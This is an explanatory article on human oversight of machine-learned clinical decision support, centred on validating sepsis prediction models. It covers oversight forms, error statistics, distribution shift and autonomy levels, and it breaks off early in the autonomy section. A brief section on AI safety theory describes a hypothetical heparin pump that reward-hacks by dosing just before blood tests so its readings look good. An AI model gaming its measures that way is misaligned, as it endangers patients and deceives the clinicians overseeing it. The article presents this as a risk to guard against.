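# Human oversight of machine-learned clinical decision support and the risk of unsafe autonomous action

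## Learned decision support and the forms human oversight takes

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians patient-specific information or recommendations. For example, it may warn a doctor that two drugs interact, or estimate which patients on a ward are becoming dangerously ill. Much of this software follows rules that people wrote. A growing share contains a learned component, whose behaviour developers fitted to data from past patients.

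Either kind can be wrong about a patient, so hospitals assign people to check it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that reduces the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. The people responsible monitor the system and intervene when they find a problem. They need to be able to do both. A nurse who notices a wrong dose but has no authority to stop the pump can only monitor. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight leaves staff responsible for harm they have no power to prevent.

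### A written rule and a learned score

In an invented example, a 68-year-old woman is two days out from bowel surgery. Her doctors suspect an infection, and the danger is sepsis, in which the body's response to infection damages its own organs. At 10:00 a nurse records a breathing rate of 22 per minute, an oxygen saturation of 95% on room air, a systolic blood pressure of 108, a pulse of 112 and a temperature of 38.4°C. She is fully alert.

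British hospitals score such readings with a written rule, the Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017). Each vital sign is given points for how far it is from normal, and a patient who needs extra oxygen gets two more. This woman scores seven: two points for breathing, one for oxygen saturation, one for blood pressure, two for pulse and one for temperature. NICE's *Managing suspected sepsis*, the guidance for the health service in England, treats a score of seven or more as high risk in a patient with suspected infection. A clinician must assess her urgently, and staff must give her intravenous antibiotics within an hour unless she has already had them for this episode.

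Anyone on the ward can redo that sum and look up where the rule does not apply. The Royal College excludes children under 16 and pregnant women, and tells staff to seek urgent review whenever they are worried, whatever the score.

Many American hospitals have a learned score for the same job. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, call the Epic Sepsis Model, which is built into Epic's record software, "perhaps the most widely implemented machine learning model in health care". Its inputs include age, diagnoses, laboratory results, vital signs, nursing assessments and medicines. The second version combines many small decision trees, each a short series of yes-or-no splits on the data. Training adds the trees one at a time, and each new tree reduces the errors left by the earlier ones. Dutta and colleagues trained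 their hospitals' copy on about 250,000 patient visits. The training process, rather than a committee, set how much a pulse of 112 counts, and that weight can change with the patient's other readings.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software turns 66 features of the record into a score from 0 to 100 and recalculates it every 15 minutes. Each health system picks a threshold, the score above which an alert appears. Suppose the woman's score is 14 at 09:45 and 31 at 10:15, after her new readings and a blood result have reached the record. If the threshold is 25, her doctor now gets an alert. (A higher score means a higher risk of sepsis, but a score of 31 does not mean a 31% chance.) The doctor examines her and may start antibiotics, order more tests, or decide that blood loss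 explains the fast pulse and dismiss the alert. The score does not affect her care until someone responds to it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data*, a 2026 review, accordingly attributes much of the benefit of such systems to the clinician's confirmation and response.

Learned components are attractive because written rules don't work well with the breadth of information used in diagnosis, but learned components are harder to inspect and correct. Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, give the example of a drug withdrawn over safety concerns. Staff can edit a written rule by hand the same day, but a learned system may keep recommending the old drug because there are no past data from which to learn the new practice.

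### Counting the errors

The table shows what a sepsis alert might do across 1,000 invented patients, 40 of whom have sepsis.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 24 | 120 | 144 |
| No alert | 16 | 840 | 856 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags, here 24 of 40, or 60%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, here 840 of 960, or 87.5%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, here 24 of 144, or about 17%, so a doctor who answers every alert will find sepsis about one time in six.

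Those proportions are close to real ones. Tuttle and colleagues ran the Epic model on 31,951 hospital stays, 3.3% of which involved sepsis, without showing its scores to staff. At a threshold of 25, the sensitivity was 62%, the specificity 87.6% and the positive predictive value 14.5%, or about six false alerts for every true one. Those figures count each stay once. When they evaluated the scores hour by hour, which is closer to how clinicians see them, the positive predictive value fell to about 4%.

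The low value comes mostly from the rarity of sepsis, as the formula shows:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Prevalence is the share of patients who have the condition. If 200 of the 1,000 patients had sepsis and the model's sensitivity and specificity were unchanged, it would give 120 true alerts and 100 false ones, and the positive predictive value would rise to 55%. A positive predictive value that a vendor measured in intensive care is therefore a poor guide to the value on a general ward.

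Lowering the threshold would catch some of the 16 missed patients but produce more false alerts. Dutta and colleagues found that a threshold of 9 gave their locally trained copy a sensitivity of 82.4% and a positive predictive value of 11.4%, so clinicians would have had to assess nearly nine patients to find one with sepsis. Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on how harmful a missed case is and how many staff are free to respond.

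Overall accuracy does not reflect this choice. The system in the table is right about 864 patients in 1,000. A system that never raised an alert would be right about 960 but would miss every case of sepsis. Challen and colleagues use the term "insensitivity to impact" for this fault, in which developers train a model to be right as often as possible without regard to which mistakes do the most harm. They point out that dermatologists tend to over-diagnose when a mole might be malignant, which protects patients but lowers the dermatologists' measured accuracy.

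All these figures come from particular patients, and a model may do worse on others. One reason is overfitting, in which a model learns peculiarities of its training data that do not hold for new patients. For example, a sepsis model might give weight to a bed number because several infected patients happened to occupy that bed. It would then do better on its training records than on new patients, even in the same hospital.

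Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. The patients may be older, the laboratory may have new equipment, or doctors may have changed when they order a test. Challen and colleagues cite an eye-scan system that worked well on one make of scanner and poorly on another. Learned systems are often bad at detecting such a change and can keep producing confident predictions that are wrong.

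### Three forms of oversight

Hospitals can place people at different distances from the single case.

| Form | Who acts, and when | What it can stop | What it cannot stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case-by-case review | A clinician approves or rejects each output before it takes effect | A wrong output for this patient, if the clinician recognises it | Errors the clinician accepts, and cases where the system produced no output |
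| Exception review | A clinician sees only the cases that the system or a rule refers, before the action or soon after it | Errors among the referred cases | A confident error that nothing refers |
| Programme-level oversight | A safety officer or committee studies aggregate results and can restrict or stop the system | The same fault in later patients | Harm to the patients whose results revealed the fault |

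The sepsis alert, as described so far, comes under case-by-case review, which much of the literature calls "human in the loop". In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's own privacy regulator, treats the moment before an output takes effect as critical because a person can still prevent harm. But the clinician can do this only with enough time and information to form an independent view, and automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice despite evidence against it, makes that harder. The American Medical Informatics Association's *Proposed Policy Positions* (2026) rejects "clinician checks output" as a sufficient safeguard. It calls for clinicians and patients to be involved in the design, and for named people to be responsible for approving a system and monitoring it after launch.

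Exception review saves most of that labour. For example, the sepsis software could order blood tests itself when a score is very high and send borderline scores to a doctor. In *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026) call a similar arrangement "human on the loop", where the system starts an action and staff review selected cases afterwards. They ask whether the right cases reach a person and whether staff find errors while there is still time to correct them.

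When clinicians review only the cases a system refers to them, oversight depends on the system referring the right ones. The European Data Protection Supervisor lists the belief that automated systems will hand over unusual cases as a flawed assumption. Even a system that registers high uncertainty may continue if its designers gave it no way to stop. Challen and colleagues recommend that a system withhold a prediction when its confidence is low or its information is incomplete, but a model may assign high confidence to wrong predictions for patients unlike those in its training data. A written rule, such as one that refers every pregnant patient, works regardless of the model's confidence. Reviewing a random sample of unreferred cases does too, though it will usually find errors after the fact.

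Programme-level oversight can reveal faults that no reviewer would notice by checking one patient at a time. A doctor who sees one missed case of sepsis cannot tell whether it was bad luck or a defect in the system. A safety officer with three months of results can see that the system misses twice as many cases in one group of patients as in another, and can have it retrained, restricted or switched off. This kind of oversight finds faults late, because the evidence comes from patients the system has already failed.

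The forms of oversight work best together because they have different gaps. In an example from Gaube and colleagues, a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report for one patient, safety officers watch for a pattern in such errors, and a clinical lead suspends the tool for the affected conditions. Even in what Poursoltan and colleagues call "automated" use, difficult cases can still reach a person, so this use combines exception review with programme-level oversight. They also say that more automation is not a goal in itself, and that case-by-case review may always be the right arrangement for many uses.

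### When the software acts

An autonomous action is a clinical action that takes effect without a person approving that particular case. Suppose the hospital in the table lets its sepsis software order antibiotics, and nurses give them on that order. The model's 120 false alerts, which previously led to 120 bedside assessments, now lead to 120 people without sepsis receiving a drug they may not need. Some of them may be allergic to it, and staff cannot take back a dose the way they can cancel a mistaken blood test.

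A fault in a model also affects every similar patient until somebody changes the software, whereas different doctors tend to make different mistakes, which a colleague on the next shift may correct. The fault can spread well beyond one hospital. Dutta and colleagues report that 78 health care organisations were running the second version of the Epic model by May 2025. Local training makes the copies differ, but the vendor sets the design and inputs for all of them.

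*MDEF-AI*, a 2026 framework for evaluating clinical decision support, highlights systems that fail to raise an alarm when they should. A missed alarm leaves no log entry to review, so the hospital records the missed diagnosis as the clinician's omission. While the software only advises, nurses continue their usual rounds and may find some of the 16 missed patients anyway. They are less likely to find them if the hospital cuts those rounds and relies on the software instead.

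For reasons like these, AMIA wants the strictest regulation for systems that act directly on patient data, and considers software that works through a clinician generally lower in risk. This distinction is less clear in practice. The European Data Protection Supervisor argues that a decision is in effect automated if a clinician accepts an output simply because a computer produced it.

### From AI safety theory to the clinic

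These worries reached medicine partly through general research on AI. In 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which listed ways that learning systems acting on their own could cause accidents. In 2019, Challen and colleagues applied that list to health care, added problems of their own, and sorted the problems by how soon they expected each to matter. They classed distributional shift as a short-term problem and complacency among clinicians using a usually reliable system as a medium-term one.

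A hypothetical long-term example is a pump that gives heparin, a drug that prevents clotting, and keeps learning from its own results. The pump might try dangerously large doses to reach its target sooner, which is called "unsafe exploration". It might also give a pulse of the drug just before each blood test, so that the readings would look good while the patient's clotting stayed unstable. This is called "reward hacking", which means scoring well on a measure without achieving the task.

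The term "unscalable oversight" has been used for systems that need more monitoring than people can supply, such as a heparin regime that required constant, expensive blood tests or an insulin pump that worked only if the patient reported everything they ate. Oversight of decision support is more often limited by clinicians' time. At three minutes each, the 144 alerts in the table would take a doctor more than seven hours.

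Challen and colleagues thought autonomous systems were still a long way from practical use in medicine, but they mainly had in mind systems that keep learning while in use. A fixed model can also act if it is connected to the ordering system. In January 2026, Utah waived some of its laws so that a chatbot called Doctronic could renew prescriptions. Perrone reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) that doctors review every order in the first phase and that, as of July, the company expected to move soon to fully automated refills.

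## Testing the model for overfitting and distribution shift

Before a hospital asks clinicians to supervise a model, it should find out where the model fails. Clinicians who know that a sepsis score does poorly in patients over 70 can examine those patients more closely. If the score does poorly in most patients, the hospital can decide not to use it.

### Why errors rise on new patients

Developers train a model by adjusting it until it makes few mistakes on past patients. Its error rate on those patients is the training error. A hospital cares about the error rate on patients who weren't in the training data, which is usually higher.

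Let x stand for the information the model receives about a patient, y for whether the patient has the condition, and f(x) for the model's answer. The loss L is 1 when the answer is wrong and 0 when it is right. For n training patients:

Training error = (1/n) × [L(f(x₁), y₁) + … + L(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Let P be the population the training patients came from and Q the population of another hospital. R(P) is the model's average loss over everyone in P, and R(Q) is its average loss over Q. The rise in error at the new hospital then has two parts:

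R(Q) − training error = [R(P) − training error] + [R(Q) − R(P)]

Overfitting causes the difference between the training error and R(P), and distribution shift causes the difference between R(P) and R(Q). Suppose a model makes errors on 4% of its training patients, 7% of new patients at the same hospital and 18% of patients at another hospital. Overfitting then accounts for 3 percentage points of the increase in error, and distribution shift accounts for the other 11.

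Developers usually estimate R(P) with a random split. They shuffle one hospital's records, train the model on perhaps 80% of them and test it on the rest. This exposes a model that has memorised its training patients, because the test patients are new to it. But the test patients used the same wards, scanners and laboratories as the training patients, in the same months, so the split gives no information about R(Q). In the example, the developers would report an error rate of 7%, and the second hospital would have to find its 18% error rate itself.

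A random split can understate overfitting if developers shuffle records instead of patients. A patient with five X-rays might then have four in the training set and one in the test set, and the model could score well by matching the fifth to the other four. The usual precaution is to put all of a patient's records in the same set.

### Three kinds of shift

The joint probability of a patient's data and condition, P(x, y), factors in two ways:

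P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y|x) = P(y) × P(x|y)

P(x) describes which kinds of patients arrive, P(y) is the prevalence of the condition, and P(y|x) is the chance that a patient with a particular record has it. Any of these can differ between two hospitals.

In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y|x) stays the same. For example, a hospital might take over a nursing home's patients. An 88-year-old with a given set of readings has the same risk as before, but the model was trained on few such people and may estimate that risk badly. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) can show the effect. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Tuttle and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.86 for the Epic Sepsis Model across all ages but 0.75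 in patients over 69. A hospital with mostly elderly patients should expect an AUROC nearer 0.75.

In prior shift, P(y) changes and P(x|y) does not. The disease looks the same but is more or less common. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% had findings of pneumonia, and from an Indiana network, where 1.0% did. If prevalence were the only difference, a hospital could correct each predicted risk with the odds, where odds are p ÷ (1 − p):

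New odds = old odds × (odds of the new prevalence ÷ odds of the old prevalence)

A predicted risk of 20% at Mount Sinai is equivalent to odds of 0.25. The prevalence odds are 0.52 at Mount Sinai and 0.0101 in Indiana, so the same X-ray in Indiana would give odds of 0.25 × 0.0101 ÷ 0.52, or about 0.005, which is a risk of about 0.5%.

In concept shift, P(y|x) itself changes, so the same record implies a different probability of the outcome. Dutta and colleagues provide an unusually clean example because they tested a model on the same 198,494 hospital visits under three official definitions of sepsis, keeping the records and the model's scores identical. Under Sepsis-3, the definition most common in research, there were 5,832 cases (AUROC 0.89). There were 2,366 under the definition based on Medicare's quality measure (AUROC 0.94) and 3,881 under the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's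 surveillance definition (AUROC 0.85).

The three kinds of shift need different remedies. A formula can correct for prior shift, but covariate shift may require training data from more patients of the new kind, and concept shift requires new labels. Moving a model to another hospital usually involves all three at once, and each can also develop in a system that is already running.

### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

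Some of the best evidence on distribution shift comes from research on shortcut learning in chest X-ray models between 2018 and 2021. In shortcut learning, a model relies on something that accompanies a disease in the training data but is not part of the disease.

Zech and colleagues trained a neural network on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. Its AUROC for pneumonia was 0.931 on new X-rays from those two hospitals and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. However, it was only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH X-rays alone.

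A model can do better on a mixture of X-rays from two hospitals than on those from either one, because pneumonia was about 30 times as common at Mount Sinai as at NIH. In the mixture, a random X-ray with pneumonia probably came from Mount Sinai and a random one without it probably came from NIH, so a model can rank most such pairs correctly by identifying where each X-ray was taken. Zech and colleagues checked this with a rule that ignored the image and ranked X-rays by hospital alone, which achieved an AUROC of 0.861.

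A second network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

To test whether the difference in prevalence caused the problem, the researchers built artificial training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. When both hospitals had a pneumonia rate of 5%, the AUROC was 0.739 on new X-rays from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUROC rose to 0.899 at the training hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana, so a developer who looked only at the internal result would have picked the model that did worse there.

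Every figure comes from patients the network had not trained on, so this was not overfitting in the usual sense. The Indiana results are imprecise, however, because only 39 of its X-rays showed pneumonia. The 95% confidence interval around 0.815 runs from 0.745 to 0.885. Networks trained at one hospital did not perform significantly worse in Indiana than at the hospital where they were trained.

Training and testing at a single hospital does not remove the problem either. At Mount Sinai, a network could always tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% versus 32.8%).

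The COVID-19 pandemic produced a more extreme case. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt models like those that other groups had reported as highly accurate (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020; final version 2021). The X-rays of patients with COVID-19 came from published figures and websites, while those of patients without it came from NIH. Any difference between the sources therefore matched the diagnosis perfectly, which the researchers call worst-case confounding. The models lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in Spain.

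DeGrave and colleagues then looked for the shortcuts directly. They swapped the left-right markers between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. The marker from the positive image raised the model's log-odds of COVID-19 in the negative one by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and almost none had as large an effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image also raised the predicted risk, because patients were positioned differently in the two sources.

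Simpler models had the same problem, so the network's complexity did not cause it. The gap also remained when the researchers counted only patients in whom a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19. They checked this because concept shift was another possible explanation. Published X-rays probably show obvious disease, whereas a Spanish patient could count as positive on a laboratory test alone.

Testing at another hospital can still miss a shortcut if the shortcut works there too. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex at both the original hospitals and new ones, so a model could exploit a difference in infection rates between men and women in both settings. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube. A model that detects the tube would look accurate at any hospital but miss the untreated patients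 who need the diagnosis.

These particular models probably harmed few patients. According to the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington department where DeGrave worked, at least one of them reached several hospitals, but it was unclear whether any clinician used it for care. Shortcut learning has remained a problem since the pandemic. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) showed that even an image's contrast and sharpness can act as shortcuts, and *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* (2026) still treats shortcut learning as a major concern.

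A model's performance can drop only slightly at a new site. In *Dual-domain adversarial learning and feature constraint for unsupervised anomaly detection* (2026), a chest X-ray model trained on one public dataset had an AUROC of 0.813 on another, compared with 0.831 for a model trained on that second dataset. Hospitals have to measure the loss because they can't assume it will be large or small.

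### Altering the input

The marker swap is an example of a more general method. A tester changes something that should not affect the answer and checks that the output stays the same, then changes something that should affect it and checks that the output changes too.

A medical language model may have seen published exam questions during training, so a high score on them can reflect memorization, a form of overfitting. To check for this, a tester can reword each question, reorder the answer options or replace the correct option with "none of the above". The tester can also add a fact that should change the answer, such as a penicillin allergy in a patient who needs an antibiotic.

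A model's average score can hide how often its correct answers depend on a question's wording. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly in their original wording and 85 after rewording. The score drops by only five, but if the model was right both times on only 78 questions, 12 correct answers depended on the original wording and seven on the new one. A clinician who types a question in their own words cannot know whether the model answers that wording correctly, so testers should report the share of questions that the model gets right in every version.

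### Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. University of Michigan researchers tested the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital and found an AUROC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021).

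Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays in the study. The model flagged 843 of these and missed 1,709, for a sensitivity of 33%. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays altogether, so its positive predictive value was 843 ÷ 6,971, or 12%. The other 6,128 stays with alerts were among the 35,903 without sepsis, which gives a specificity of 83%. Alerts might have helped only the 183 flagged patients who had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time, or 7% of all sepsis cases.

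The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures to how Epic defined its outcome. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, which they sometimes miss. The model also took antibiotic orders as an input, so a doctor's suspicion could raise the score.

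The model's performance also varied between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common.

### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic released the second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems. Each system had first fine-tuned the model, adjusting its parameters to that system's own past patients. The researchers set the threshold at each site to flag 60% of sepsis cases, so they could compare the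 sites at equal sensitivity.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Visits with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 38.9% | 44.2% | 71.5% | 60.3% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
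| Positive predictive value | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

A hospital should not copy another's threshold, because the same threshold can perform differently at each site. Epic recommends a starting threshold of 25. At Michigan, that would catch fewer than 60% of cases, since reaching 60% required a threshold of 14. At Emory, it would catch more than 60% but raise more false alerts than the threshold of 37. These differences remained after every site had fine-tuned the model.

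Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at recognising sepsis that patients already have when they arrive than sepsis that develops in hospital. It did best at Emory and MetroHealth, where more of the cases began in the emergency department. Michigan and Oregon contributed only large referral hospitals, whose patients tend to have more complicated illnesses.

Version 2 was clearly better than version 1, which the researchers ran silently on the same patients. Version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four sites, and its positive predictive value was 0.07 to 0.14 at the same sensitivity. Version 2 also remained fairly accurate, with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90, when the researchers counted only scores from before a clinician had ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test.

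The study probably makes version 2 look better than it is. Its definition of sepsis required doctors to have ordered cultures and antibiotics. Version 2 was raising live alerts during the study, and an alert can prompt those orders, so the patient may then be recorded as a sepsis case that the model appears to have predicted. Version 1 ran silently, so its predictions could not prompt orders. Wong and colleagues reply that recorded sepsis rates did not change when version 2 was introduced and that the sites had previously used version 1's alerts. This makes a large effect less likely but doesn't rule out a small one.

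Following Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour if the patient had no blood count yet, and left out anyone who met the criteria for sepsis in that time. This second exclusion removed 30.1% of sepsis cases at Michigan and between 9.8% and 20.0% elsewhere. If Michigan's excluded patients count as missed, sensitivity falls from 60% to about 42%. Doctors may have recognised many of those patients without help, but the hospital can't credit the model with finding them.

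Every site fine-tuned the model, so the study also can't show how well the original works. Tuttle and colleagues tested the original at three Boston-area hospitals and found an AUROC of 0.86 per stay, which was within the range that Wong and colleagues found. The two studies differ in their patients and methods, so the comparison doesn't prove that fine-tuning is useless.

### Counting patients or counting predictions

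The model calculates a new score every 15 minutes, so evaluators must decide what counts as one test. In a per-patient evaluation, they take the highest score from each stay and check whether it crossed the threshold before sepsis began. In a per-prediction evaluation, they take every score and check whether sepsis followed within a fixed time, such as 12 hours.

At Michigan, staff would have to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. When Wong and colleagues counted individual predictions instead of patients, sepsis followed one in 35 high scores within 12 hours and one in 69 within four hours. Counted this way, a patient whose score stays high for six hours counts 24 times rather than once, and a high score 20 hours before the onset of sepsis counts as a false alarm rather than a success.

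Tuttle and colleagues argue that the per-patient method is biased in the model's favour. Their version used the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. It therefore did not count earlier false alarms in patients who later developed sepsis. Patients without sepsis also had much shorter stays (a median of 4.7 hours, against 6.8 days), which left the model less time to raise a false alarm. The AUROC was 0.86 per patient and 0.62 per prediction.

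That drop is larger than in the other studies. Wong and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 per prediction with a 12-hour window, and Dutta and colleagues found 0.84 with an eight-hour window. Both used fine-tuned or locally trained models, which may explain some of the difference. The evaluation method may also explain some of it. Tuttle and colleagues calculated a separate AUROC for each hour after admission and averaged the results, so predicting higher risk soon after arrival, when sepsis is more common, did not raise the model's score. It does raise the score in an evaluation that pools all hours, much as recognising the hospital raised a network's score on Zech's mixed test set.

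Hospitals often mute repeat alerts for several hours to reduce workload. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUROC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance, because early false alarms silenced later alerts that came closer to the onset of sepsis. Wong and colleagues recommend muting, and found that it substantially reduced the number of alerts without making them more accurate. A hospital that plans to mute alerts should therefore test the model with the mute switched on.

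The time window for counting an alert as correct can change a result just as much. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) studied version 1 in two Texas emergency departments, where the model raised alerts in 7,183 visits. Its positive predictive value was 7.6% if sepsis had to occur within six hours of the alert and 31.4% if it could occur at any time in the stay. The higher figure includes alerts that came after the sepsis and so did not predict it, which happened in half of the visits with both an alert and sepsis.

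The per-patient figure suits a decision that staff make once, such as adding someone to a watch list, while the per-prediction figure suits repeated alerts.

### Bayes' rule on the Michigan figures

The earlier formula for positive predictive value is a form of Bayes' rule. Michigan's figures (a prevalence of 4.1%, a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.83, so a false-positive rate of 0.17) give:

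Positive predictive value = (0.60 × 0.041) ÷ [(0.60 × 0.041) + (0.17 × 0.959)] = 0.0246 ÷ (0.0246 + 0.1630) = 0.131

The rule is easier to use with odds. A patient with sepsis is 3.5 times as likely to trigger an alert as one without it (0.60 ÷ 0.17). An alert multiplies the odds of sepsis by this number, called the likelihood ratio. At Michigan, an alert raises the odds from 0.043 to 0.151, which is again a probability of 13%.

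With Michigan's sensitivity and specificity, other prevalences would give:

| Prevalence of sepsis | Positive predictive value | Patients assessed per case found |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 29 |
| 1.8% | 6% | 16 |
| 4.1% | 13% | 8 |
| 10% | 28% | 4 |
| 20% | 47% | 2 |

In practice, sensitivity and specificity don't stay the same. At MetroHealth, where prevalence was 1.8%, the table predicts a positive predictive value of 6%, but the actual value was 20%. The model's specificity there was 0.96, so the likelihood ratio was about 15. Dutta and colleagues found the opposite pattern inside their hospitals. Sepsis was more common among patients admitted from the emergency department (10%, against 2.9% overall), but the model's AUROC among them was only 0.75, because sick patients are harder to tell apart from one another than from people who soon go home. A hospital can use Bayes' rule to predict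 the effect of a change in prevalence, but it still has to measure sensitivity and specificity on its own patients.

### A sequence of tests

The tests below are listed from least to most expensive. Before running them, the hospital should decide on the model version, the definition of the condition and the results it will accept, so that nobody can adjust the standard to fit the outcome.

1. **Split by time.** Train on earlier patients and test on later ones, with no patient in both groups. Dutta and colleagues trained their copy on visits from early 2023, tested it on visits from March to August 2024 and found no decline from week to week. The result can be much worse. In *Assessment of a deep learning model for COVID-19 classification on chest radiographs* (2023), a model's AUROC fell from 0.76 on its original test set to 0.67 on a larger and more recent one.

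2. **Test at other sites.** Many developers skip this step. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* (2026), a review of models for intensive-care patients with sepsis, found external validation in 27 of 75 studies and prospective evidence in three. A good average from other hospitals is not enough. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* (2026) combined eight studies of short-range prediction and got an average AUROC of 0.894, but estimated that a new study could find anything from 0.629 to 0.977. At this stage testers should also look for shortcuts by altering inputs and by checking how well a trivial rule does, such as one based only on the ward or the scanner.

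3. **Test subgroups and settings.** At a threshold of 25, Tuttle and colleagues found a sensitivity of 35% in patients under 34. In patients over 69 the specificity was 68%, so about a third of those without sepsis triggered an alert. Results by sex and race were similar. Small groups give imprecise answers: only 54 of the younger patients had sepsis, so the true sensitivity could be anywhere from roughly a quarter to a half. Settings matter as well. Dutta and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

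4. **Calibrate locally.** A model is calibrated if, among patients to whom it assigns a risk of 20%, about 20% have the condition. A high AUROC doesn't guarantee this, since it depends only on the ranking of patients. *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care* (2025), an overview of systematic reviews, found that they rarely addressed calibration. Where the output is a score with no fixed meaning, as with Epic's, the hospital should work out what each level has meant for its own patients and choose the threshold from that. It may need more than one. The best balance in Dutta's hospitals was at 9 for all patients and at 18 for those admitted from the emergency department.

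The hospital should stop the project, whatever the model's average score, if a trivial rule does about as well as the model, if an irrelevant marker changes the model's answers, or if most of the correct alerts arrive after doctors have started treatment. If the model fails only in one subgroup, the hospital may be able to exclude those patients and use the model for the rest, provided that staff know who is excluded. If the confidence interval includes values below the minimum, the hospital needs data from more patients before it can decide.

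The project should also stop if no threshold gives both enough sensitivity and few enough false alerts. For example, suppose a hospital requires the model to catch 60% of sepsis cases and has enough staff to assess five flagged patients for each case found, which means a positive predictive value of at least 20%. Based on the figures from Wong and colleagues, version 2 would go on to a silent trial at Oregon, Emory and MetroHealth, but not at Michigan, where staff would have to assess eight flagged patients for each case found.

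## Deciding what the system may do without approval

Testing shows how well a model ranks patients, but the hospital still has to decide what the software may do with the ranking. The software can display a sepsis score in a corner of the record, use the score to fill in an antibiotic order for a doctor to sign, or send that order straight to the pharmacy. The model makes the same errors in each case, but the consequences for patients differ greatly, so hospitals should set permissions for each action rather than for the model as a whole.

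### Five levels of autonomy

*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026, *Journal of Medical Internet Research*) proposes a five-level scale and assigns a level to each combination of a task and an action, in the workflow where staff use it. The sepsis examples below are invented.

| Level | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | The record shows the patient's score |
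| A1 | Advisory decision support | An alert recommends assessing the patient for sepsis |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | The software fills in an antibiotic order, and a doctor signs it before it goes out |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | The software sends the order itself, within limits the hospital has set |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | The software starts, changes and stops treatment over several days as the patient responds |

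The level of autonomy depends mainly on whether the software can carry out the action and whether a person must approve it for each patient. Liu and Liu also describe how strongly the output influences the decision, how far ahead the system acts and whether its scope can change.

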